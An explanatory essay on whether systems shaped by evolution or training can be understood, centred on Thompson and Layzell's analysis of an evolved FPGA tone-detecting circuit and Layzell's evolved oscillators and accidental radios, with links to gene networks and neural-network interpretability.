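# Can evolved or trained systems be understood? Evidence from evolved circuits, gene networks and neural networks

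## What would it mean to understand a system that nobody designed?

An optimised system is shaped by repeated selection or adjustment toward a measured result, without anyone planning its parts. Living cells, trained neural networks and the electronic circuits that some engineers evolve by computer are all optimised systems. They work, often very well. Biologists, hardware engineers and AI researchers have asked whether people can also explain how they work, by pointing to parts with functions that a human can follow.

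John Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, recalls a talk he heard almost a decade earlier by a synthetic biologist, someone who engineers new functions into organisms. The biologist had used a genetic algorithm, a computer search that imitates breeding, to evolve an electronic circuit. He showed a printout to a colleague in electrical engineering and asked what the circuit did. The colleague refused to analyse it, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans." The biologist saw this as the root problem of his own field, where researchers can take an organism apart and study the pieces, or simulate the whole, but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

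This anecdote is recalled from memory, without the name of the speaker or the circuit, so it is not evidence about any particular device. The engineer's refusal rested entirely on where the circuit came from, not on a failed attempt to analyse it. That reasoning is useful because it raises the question of whether a system's origin can show, before anyone looks inside, that it has no explanation of the kind engineers give for their own work. Wentworth once thought it could, but later changed his mind, mostly because of evidence from cell biology.

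### Selection, breeding and descent

Natural selection is the oldest of the processes that produce optimised systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's well-known statement of its conditions. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit the advantage. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starvation and leave more long-legged offspring, so long legs spread through the population. Many rounds of this can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye. Lewontin's conditions cover traits and numbers of offspring, but not how the inside of the organism is arranged or whether anyone could understand the arrangement.

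Engineers deliberately use a similar process in genetic algorithms. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands describe the procedure for electronic hardware in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. A computer keeps a population of genotypes, strings of symbols that each encode a candidate design. It scores every design on the task and gives better designs more offspring. Under one common rule, the top-ranked design gets twice the average number. Each offspring combines stretches of its parents' strings, with a few random changes, and the cycle starts again. The computer can score designs in a simulation or on the physical device. Scoring on the device is called intrinsic evolution, and it means a design can come to depend on anything the chip happens to do.

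Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. The network contains a great many adjustable numbers, and a quantity called the loss measures how badly it does on its task. For each adjustable number $x_i$, the training program calculates how fast the loss $U$ would rise if that number grew slightly, and then moves the number a little in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\alpha \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

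Here $t$ is training time and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A genetic algorithm tries changes and keeps the ones that help, while gradient descent calculates which small changes will help before making them.

In one simple case, random mutation with selection is nearly equivalent to gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) randomly changed all the parameters of a single network, drawing each change from a bell curve of width $\sigma$. They always accepted a mutation that did not raise the loss, and accepted one that raised it by $\Delta U$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, so a larger $\beta$ made the rule stricter. They proved that as the mutations become very small, this procedure becomes gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise, even though it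 never computes a gradient. Averaging over many runs cancels the noise and leaves plain gradient descent.

The proof covers one network under small mutations. It does not extend to populations that exchange genes or to mutations that rewire the network, and Whitelam and colleagues say that those richer schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. It also does not show that a cell and a trained network will look alike inside. But it does make it harder to argue that evolved systems must be opaque because mutation is blind, while trained networks avoid the problem because their training follows a gradient. The biologist Steven Frank links evolution and training more closely in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025), which describes natural selection itself as a trial-and-error learning process that designs circuits.

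### What the three kinds of system consist of

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that leaves the factory without a fixed circuit. It holds a grid of small units called logic cells, with wiring between them. Electronic switches determine which logical function each cell computes and where it gets its inputs, and a string of configuration bits in the chip's memory sets the switches. Writing a new string creates a new circuit, which suits a genetic algorithm well because the string can serve as the genotype. Manufacturers intend the cells for digital logic, in which every signal is either 0 or 1, but physically each cell is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on an FPGA to tell two audio tones apart, and it is famous in large part because of this difference between the cells' intended use and their physical behavior.

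A gene regulatory network consists of a cell's genes and the control they exert on one another through their products. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA and, usually in the cases that matter here, translates into a protein. Some of these proteins are transcription factors, which raise or lower the activity of particular genes, including the genes for other transcription factors. These interactions can form logic gates. For example, if either of two factors can shut off a gene, that gene is active only when both factors are absent, as in a NOR gate. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors regulating genes for about 4,500 proteins, according to Wentworth's review. Animals and plants have further layers of control, such as DNA folding and RNA that is never translated into protein. Frank remarks in *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*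 that an engineer following classical control theory would have designed something simpler.

A neural network is a long calculation built from small repeated steps. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and another number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer of neurons. Language models also contain attention heads, components that carry information from one place in a text to another. People choose this architecture, and training sets the weights and biases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that tries to explain networks by the computations inside them. It points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost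 all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

When we fail to understand one of these systems, it is rarely because we don't know its elementary parts. Anyone with access to the chip or the neural network can read every configuration bit or weight, and biologists know the sequence of every gene in *E. coli*.

### How engineers keep their designs understandable

Engineers usually make sense of a large machine by dividing it into modules, which are groups of parts that interact much more with each other than with the rest of the machine. They give each module a job and restrict how modules can affect one another, so that one person can work on a module without knowing how its neighbours work inside. Finished modules become parts of larger ones. For example, gates make up an adder, an adder is part of a processor, and a programmer can use the processor without thinking about gates.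 A functional decomposition explains such a design by dividing the system into parts, giving each part a role and deriving the behaviour of the whole from those roles.

The restrictions limit what can be built, as Thompson and colleagues describe for digital electronics. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through every voltage in between, so the designer has to stop those brief transitions from influencing anything. In most chips a global clock does this by making each part wait until its neighbours have settled. The on-or-off description holds because engineers have ruled out every circuit for which it would be false.

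Intrinsic evolution works without any of this, since it scores only what the real circuit does. A signal halfway between 0 and 1 is as good as any other if it improves the score. Thompson and colleagues thought modules might still appear in evolved circuits because they help evolution, but might look radically different from the ones in conventional designs.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, which they apply equally to an engine, a piece of software and a neural network: break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, then test the hypotheses. If the tests fail, either the hypotheses or the division into parts was wrong. A human design has at least a correct division to find, but it is an assumption that an optimised system has one.

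The bioengineer Drew Endy told the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (2007) that natural systems are not designed to be easy to understand, so he would be better off building one himself. His laboratory rebuilt only part of the genome of T7, a virus that infects bacteria, and separated some genes that overlapped in the original. The virus still worked, so those overlaps were not essential, but Endy did not know how many such changes it could take at once.

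### Why evolved systems might come apart anyway

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known reason to expect separable parts in systems that nobody planned. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends only on something like an average of their behavior.

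His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are almost equal in temperature, while the rooms may still differ a good deal. After some days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the later changes. In a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers would lie in blocks, one per room, with zeros and small numbers everywhere else.

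Very few of all conceivable systems have this property, as Simon acknowledged, so it needs an explanation. He offered a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins them in tens, so an interruption costs him only a little work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 watches per million attempts, and Hora completes nine subassemblies out of ten. Hora has 111 subassemblies to make for each watch, but he also loses far less at each interruption, about 5 parts against 100. Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long:

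$$\frac{1}{111} \times \frac{100}{5} \times \frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}} \approx 4000$$

Simon concluded from the number that complex things appear much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, though he did not take it seriously as an estimate for biology. He expected the complex things we find to be mostly hierarchies, because hierarchies "have the time to evolve."

The parable fits some optimised systems better than others. A neural network has all its weights from the first step of training, so it has no partial assembly that could fall apart when work is interrupted. Simon's example of a safe fits neural networks better. A safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each takes about fifty billion billion tries to open blindly, but only about five hundred if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The example shows that search is faster when parts can be improved separately, which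 is as true of training as of evolution. It doesn't show that the resulting system will keep its parts separate.

Simon also saw that his evidence might mislead him. Complex systems without a hierarchy might "escape our observation and our understanding," in which case the world would look hierarchical because we can see only the parts that are. He thought his evolutionary argument was at least half the truth and left the rest open. Even where near-decomposability holds, it gives only the boundaries between subsystems, while a functional decomposition also needs the role each one plays. The rooms in his building are subsystems, but none of them has a function.

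### Five grades of understanding

People who disagree about whether a system is "understood" often mean different things by the word. It has at least five meanings, and the example of a bicycle is enough to show how they differ.

The most basic kind of understanding is *finding the parts that matter*. A bicycle rides as before without its bell, but without its chain the pedals spin uselessly. Removing a part or holding it fixed to see what changes is called ablation in research on neural networks, clamping in circuits and knockout in genetics. By itself, this gives only a list of the parts that matter. *Giving the parts roles* means explaining what each one does. The chain carries force from the pedals to the back wheel, which is why the bicycle can't be pedalled without it.

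*Predicting behaviour* is a separate skill. If a bicycle has 40 teeth on the front sprocket, 20 on the back and a wheel 2.1 metres around, one turn of the pedals moves it 4.2 metres. Someone who had never looked at the sprockets could get the same figure with a tape measure, but their prediction would be wrong as soon as the rider changed gear.

*Knowing the physical mechanism* means knowing how the parts do their jobs. A brake pad slows the wheel through friction between rubber and rim, and a film of water reduces that friction. A mechanic can know what the brake is for without expecting it to weaken when wet. This grade of understanding takes almost no work in a neural network, because the mechanism is arithmetic that any computer can repeat, but on a chip it can be the hardest of the five to reach.

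*Setting bounds* means establishing what the system can or cannot do across a range of conditions, including ones nobody has tried. A guarantee that the bicycle will always stop within a certain distance, wet or dry, is a bound. A hundred successful test rides would not establish that guarantee. Some bounds require very little knowledge of the parts. For example, we don't need to examine a bicycle's gears to know that it will not climb a long hill from a standstill with no motor and no rider.

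A system can therefore reach some grades and fail others, in almost any combination. Definitions of understanding tend to combine several grades. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve some other practical goal with it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs comes close to a bound, while a practical goal might need only a list of the parts that matter. For this reason, the later sections report results by grade.

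One might expect functional explanation to mostly fail for optimised systems, because a process that selects only for results does nothing to keep causes separate or parts reusable. In the talk *The iGEM Revolution*, Endy (2014) called natural genomes nearly impossible to figure out because they evolved and everything in them is tangled, dependent on context and often unique.

*Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* (de Lorenzo, 2018) suggests the opposite, that few arrangements can do a hard job reliably, so blind search and deliberate design will often arrive at the same ones. In the textbook that Wentworth reviewed, the biologist Uri Alon says that although cells "did not evolve to be comprehensible", simplifying principles make their design understandable.

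## How did the evolved tone-detecting circuit work, and how much of it was explained?

Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, studied the inner workings of the tone detector he evolved in 1996, first alone and then with his colleague Paul Layzell. The engineer in Wentworth's anecdote would not look inside an evolved circuit. Thompson and Layzell published their joint account in 1999 as *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. They thought the tone detector was probably the most bizarre and mysterious circuit that anyone had yet evolved without design constraints, so it is a hard test of whether such systems can be explained.

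### The task and the chip

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit with a simple task. It receives a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two voltages, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and should output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Such a circuit could decode data sent over a telephone line as a series of tones at two frequencies.

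Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), an article in *New Scientist*, explains that a designer would count the clock's ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, and would get ten times as many for the lower tone. Thompson provided no clock, and no resistors or capacitors outside the chip that could have served as a timer. The circuit had only 100 logic cells, each of which passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought it couldn't be done. The simplest clock that could have evolved is a ring of cells that passes a signal round and round, but Thompson reckoned that it would need far more than 100 cells.

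The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA that was not yet on sale. It has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours. It can compute any logical function of two inputs, or act as a multiplexer, a switch that uses one signal to select which of the others to pass on. On each of its four sides, a cell sends out either its own result or a signal that came in from another side, so it can carry its neighbours' signals while computing something unrelated. Each wire inside the chip carries signals in only one direction, so no configuration can damage the chip by connecting two outputs together. The computer could therefore try any configuration.

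Eighteen bits set each cell, which makes 1,800 bits for the corner and about $10^{542}$ possible configurations. The whole experiment tested about 250,000.

### Five thousand generations

Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To make each new generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49. Two parents exchanged stretches of bits with probability 0.7, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average.

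To score a string, the computer reset the chip, loaded the configuration and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading $i_t$ for the circuit's output during burst $t$. If $S_1$ is the set of five 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of five 10 kHz bursts, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\, k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

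with $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs as much as possible between the two tones. Because of the absolute value, it makes no difference which tone gets the high output.

Thompson adjusted the odd-looking constants until a circuit that merely connected its input to its output scored zero. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two square waves themselves, so when both constants were 1, this useless circuit got a small score and the population never improved on it. He had also tried a cruder test, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a 1, but it failed because the search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

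An oscilloscope on the output pin let Thompson watch the best circuit of each generation.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple | copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional low pulses | copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady 5 V | copy of the input |
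| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

By generation 1,400 the population had lost its neat response to the lower tone, and by generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped. Thompson ran the program to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of that generation as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on tests, which took five seconds each.

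The intermediate stages also showed that the cells were acting as amplifiers, which is what they physically are. The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, and the output hovered at a voltage slightly below the normal high level. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer." The final circuit's output looks perfectly digital, but the score rewarded exactly that, so the output is not evidence that the inside of the circuit behaves digitally too.

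### Which cells mattered

The final circuit was full of feedback loops, and Thompson could see no modules in it. This didn't surprise him, because the way the strings encoded circuits didn't favour modules.

He first traced every path through the wires and cells that reached the output, and crossed out everything else. About half of the cells and wires remained. He counted every input to a cell as one that might matter, even when the cell's logical function ignored it, because nobody knew how these cells behave in feedback loops without a clock.

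Next, a program picked a cell at random, clamped its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and picked another cell. The tests were longer than those used during evolution, to catch small losses in performance. For some cells in the top left corner, clamping any one did too little harm for even these tests to detect, but the loss was obvious once the program had clamped them all. Thompson dealt with these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp in case a rare spike appeared.

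This left a working circuit of 32 cells. The score did not reward small circuits, but Thompson suspected that evolution had still favoured them. In genetic algorithms like his, populations can drift towards designs that most mutations do not harm, and fewer mutations can damage a circuit that depends on fewer cells.

Thompson had already crossed out some cells when tracing paths because no wire led from their results to the output, directly or through other cells. Yet clamping a few of these cells, which he shaded grey in his diagram, made the circuit perform worse. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top left corner did only slight harm, adding a few stray pulses to the output or a small delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right badly damaged the circuit. That cell also carried two live signals between its neighbours, but its own result had no path to the output.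 Thompson proposed that grey cells affected components right next to them, perhaps through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current or voltage in one wire disturbs another.

### Heat, cold and a new patch of silicon

Thompson tested in several ways whether the circuit, which depended on such delicate physical effects, would fail as soon as conditions changed. He found it sensitive to changes but not especially fragile.

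He first tested the circuit with tones that had not been used during its evolution. With the chip at 31.2 °C, about the temperature at which the circuit had evolved, the output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits, the output switched back and forth between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The two tones the circuit had evolved to distinguish were well outside this range.

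Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Heat raised the frequencies at which the output switched, and cold lowered them. At 43.0 °C the output for the higher tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C the output for the lower tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range that the population had experienced during evolution. An ordinary digital circuit usually behaves the same way over a much wider range, then fails abruptly near its limit.

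Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had fully recovered. When he moved that population back to the original corner, its best circuit again did worse, but another member worked perfectly. Performance also fell on a different chip of the same type. Thompson proposed to evolve circuits that did not depend on a particular chip or region by scoring each one on about ten chips at different temperatures.

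At this stage Thompson knew which cells mattered and how the circuit responded to many conditions, but not how it distinguished the tones. He told Davidson that the feedback loops probably made delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original, but he added, "really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works."

### From a mystery to a logic diagram

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, the second analysis of the circuit, Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may not divide clearly into parts with distinct functions. They proposed asking precise questions about behaviour instead, and cared most about whether an engineer could rely on the circuit to keep working.

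They listed eight tactics for finding out how an evolved circuit works. An analyst can probe the inside of the circuit, run it under abnormal conditions, apply mathematics to whichever parts allow it, simulate the circuit, or rebuild it from other components. An analyst can also measure power consumption and radio emissions, which can show when a chip is active without disturbing it. A probe inside the circuit always changes it a little and can stop it from working. The last two tactics are possible only because the circuit evolved. An analyst can study its ancestors, which may show a mechanism more plainly, before later generations refined it, and its relatives in the final population, which may do the same job in slightly different ways.

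The circuit's output was always fully high or fully low, even when it flickered, which suggested that at least part of the circuit behaved digitally. The researchers therefore provisionally assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, labelled A, B and C.

The diagram could not fully explain the circuit, because it contained feedback loops with no clock to control them. But whenever the incoming square wave goes high, a cascade of gates whose outputs are fixed by a single input breaks every loop in parts A and B. An AND gate with one input at 0 gives 0 whatever its other input does, and an OR gate with one input at 1 gives 1. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these two parts reach fixed values, which they hold until the wave goes low again.

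Part C is built around a multiplexer. While part B is static, this multiplexer passes on its own previous output, which returns to it unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds. A loop like this can oscillate briefly, but it is most stable when it holds one value. The circuit's output comes from this loop.

### A circuit that stands still while it measures

Thompson and Layzell then discovered that a single high pulse was enough to set the circuit's output, although the population had never received an isolated pulse during evolution. A pulse of 50 microseconds, as long as the high half of one 10 kHz cycle, made the output go high, and further short pulses left it there. One pulse of 500 microseconds, the high half of a 1 kHz cycle, made it go low. The output changed only after the pulse ended, and reached the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. The gaps between pulses could be any length of at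 least 200 nanoseconds.

This was hard to reconcile with the logic diagram, in which parts A and B are inactive for more than 99.9% of even the short pulse. Part C showed no activity either. Yet as soon as the pulse ended, the circuit responded differently depending on how long it had lasted. Thompson and Layzell called this astonishing and began checking whether the circuit was really inactive during the pulse.

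The researchers measured the circuit's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these probes upset the circuit or stopped it working, but the researchers observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and saw no activity. Spikes too brief to show up at the pin might still have been circulating, so they designed a small detector by hand, using two cells on the chip, that would trip if a spike passed. A spike strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have tripped it, and none did.

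The results ruled out Thompson's earlier guess about delayed copies of the signal, because no signal was circulating that could interfere. They also meant that the logic diagram did not include whatever measured the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA in two ways, and both failed. They first simulated it with a standard electronics program, trying many combinations of time delays and stray capacitances. Like the real circuit, the simulated one stopped changing within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, but it never distinguished long pulses from short ones. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version did not work either. Both attempts had the right logic and roughly the right delays, so the original must have depended on some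 other physical property of the FPGA.

### What an ancestor revealed

Thompson had saved data from the run for later analysis, so he and Layzell could go back to the first circuit that responded to frequency. This ancestor's output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated stably for a long time at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower of the two frequencies.

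The two circuits had the same logic diagram. The mutations between them had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell's function did not use. Such changes would have no effect in an idealised digital circuit, but here they determined whether the circuit could sense the length of a pulse. This difference in behaviour was also further evidence against circulating spikes, since both circuits had identical feedback loops.

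Using the ancestor as a guide, Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit and could then follow almost everything that happens during one pulse. When the input goes high, parts A and B freeze and part C holds the previous answer. Meanwhile, something in the chip changes with time, so part A's starting state depends on the length of the pulse. When the input goes low, part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on that starting state. In the first 100 nanoseconds, parts B and C turn differences in the oscillation into a steady high or low. The loop in part C then keeps the output constant while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate.

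Thompson and Layzell were able to simulate the later steps, in which B and C turn part A's oscillation into an answer. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial in the simulation, which helped explain what the grey cells do. Every grey cell is next to or part of the path of one of these signals, and varying the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells fine-tune the most sensitive delays. This is also consistent with the severe damage caused by clamping the grey cell at the bottom right, if the timing of the two signals running through it matters.

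Thompson and Layzell could not explain one step, which was how something in the chip changes slowly enough to distinguish 50 microseconds from 500. They ruled out activity in the circuit, warming of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate lingers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was an unknown parasitic capacitance, meaning a part of the chip that unintentionally stores a little electric charge and slowly fills or drains during the pulse.

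### How much they explained

The five grades of understanding give this circuit a mixed record.

| Grade | What Thompson and Layzell achieved |
|---|---|
| Finding the parts that matter | Mostly achieved: 32 of the 100 cells, but not the physical element that measures the pulse |
| Giving the parts roles | Mostly achieved for parts A, B and C and the grey cells |
| Predicting behaviour | Good from measurements of the real circuit; a simulation of the whole never worked |
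| Knowing the physical mechanism | Not achieved for the timing effect |
| Setting bounds | A reasoned case against long-term misbehaviour, short of a proof |

The second row is surprising because Thompson had seen no modules in the wiring, and he and Layzell had warned that a functional decomposition might not exist. They did find one, though it is less tidy than an engineer would have made it. Parts B and C produce the answer together, and for a moment after each pulse C's behaviour is closely tied to that of A and B. Still, each part has a function that can be described, and these functions explain the behaviour of the whole circuit if we accept that part A starts in a different state after a long pulse than after a short one.

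The gap in the fourth row also weakens the third. Anyone with Thompson's measurements can predict what this circuit will do with a 3 kHz tone at 31 °C. But because nobody knows what stores the length of the pulse, nobody can calculate from the configuration how well the circuit will work on another chip, so it has to be tested there.

The case for the circuit's long-term reliability could be made without explaining the missing mechanism. Even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change suddenly because of its own dynamics. Each test during evolution lasted only five seconds, so a circuit with this fault could have reached the top of the population undetected. Thompson and Layzell argued that this circuit was very unlikely to have the fault, because every high half-cycle of the input forces its logic back into a stable, predictable state. With the 1 kHz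 tone, this happens a thousand times a second, so any erratic pattern among the gates would be wiped out before it could build up.

This argument depends only on the logic diagram and the observation that the circuit settles as the diagram predicts, so knowing what stores the pulse length would add little to it. Thompson and Layzell did not present the argument as a guarantee, and it isn't one. The unexplained effect is itself a kind of memory that the reset does not erase, since it is still there when the pulse ends. If it can build up over many thousands of pulses, the reset would not prevent it from doing so. The pulse tests are some evidence against such a build-up, because one long pulse was enough to reverse the output after a series of short ones. The reset also does not protect against the effects of heat or the ageing of the chip, and it happens only if the input keeps going high.

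### The version most people have heard

By 2007, Thompson and Layzell had explained how the circuit turns a difference in part A into an answer, and only one small physical effect remained unexplained. Yet the circuit had become famous as a machine that nobody understands. That description was fair in 1997, when Thompson spoke to Davidson, but Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) repeated it eight years after the second analysis, saying that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked."

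The number of cells has also changed in the retelling. Thompson gave 32 as the size of the whole working circuit, and his diagram of that circuit includes the grey cells. Davidson wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no connection to the output. Damn Interesting gave the number as 37, which is the sum of Davidson's two figures.

Popular accounts also exaggerate what the grey cells do. In the 2007 version, disabling any one of the five leaves the chip unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson reported that only one of them had a severe effect when disabled, and that those in the top left corner had slight effects. The 2007 account also suggests that magnetic fields are the most likely link between the grey cells and the rest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, credits "some type of subtle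 electromagnetic coupling." Thompson had proposed two possibilities, electromagnetic coupling and interaction through the power supply. The 1999 analysis traced the grey cells' influence to the timing of nearby signals, but did not establish which mechanism was responsible.

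## Do other evolved machines resist explanation in the same way?

Thompson and Layzell never found the part of the chip that stored the length of a pulse, and the chip itself made the search harder. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, pointed out that test equipment cannot reach the individual elements inside an FPGA, and that no practical simulation reproduces every physical property a circuit might depend on. He built a test board on which he could choose the components and probe their terminals. The board is a triangular grid of electronic switches, with sockets for small boards that carry the components. A computer can set the switches to connect the components in any combination, and can load a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

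Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating voltage. If the tone detector was hard to explain only because it sat inside a sealed chip, these circuits should have been easier.

### Ten transistors and no capacitors

Designers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, with ten transistors available.

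A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages are set just right, and a random network almost never is. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and found that this was not enough to get the search started. He then decided to reward any strong output, even noise. As Bird and Layzell define it, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz}\\[1ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

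Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ its frequency, each averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest to the highest of the 20 frequency readings is 1 for a steady signal and smaller for a wavering one. The constant $k$ converts frequency into volts, so 25 kHz counts as 3 volts. The 60 Hz limit prevents the 50 Hz hum of the British mains from counting as an oscillation.

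Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, no one had previously evolved an oscillator on real hardware that reached its target frequency. But they struggled to find out how these circuits worked. Measurements on a typical one ruled out a beat, the slow pulsation that arises when two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency overlap. When they swapped the transistors for others of the same type, the frequency changed by up to 30%. The circuits did not oscillate in simulation, even when they included all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have.

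Bird and Layzell were almost certain that the switches played an important part. Each switch acts as a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, and it sits inside an integrated circuit where a probe can reach only its input and output. So although Layzell had got rid of the FPGA, his board still had hidden parts, and a circuit of ten transistors was harder to explain than the 32 cells of the tone detector.

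### The circuits that became radios

Some circuits scored highly without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory.

A receiver of this kind needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance, or resistance to alternating current, of at least 100 million ohms. A simple test confirmed that the input was this sensitive. When someone held a hand near one of the circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earth connection. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is less direct. Bird and Layzell write that it "seems"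 the circuits amplified radio signals, and they describe no trial with the computers switched off.

The fitness function made this outcome likely. From the first generation, the amplitude term rewarded amplifiers regardless of what they amplified. The frequency term did not depend on the strength of the signal, as long as it exceeded the 10 millivolts that the measuring device needed. A faint signal at a steady 25 kHz could therefore score the full 3 volts, and it had to stay steady for only two milliseconds, the time needed to collect the 20 samples. The formula did not require the circuit to generate its own oscillation, which an engineer who asks for an oscillator would take for granted.

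The radios are easier to explain than the true oscillators, since we can at least say which part is the aerial and what the transistors do with its signal. But nobody could have found this explanation from a diagram of the ten transistors alone, because the explanation also involves the board, an open switch and computers elsewhere in the room. Other circuits evolved on the same board also depended on things no diagram would show. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it to 0 volts. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where adding a resistor in place of the oscilloscope made the circuit work.

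He had less success with some oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Loading the same configuration again restarted them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that this sequence left an electric charge that the circuit needed.

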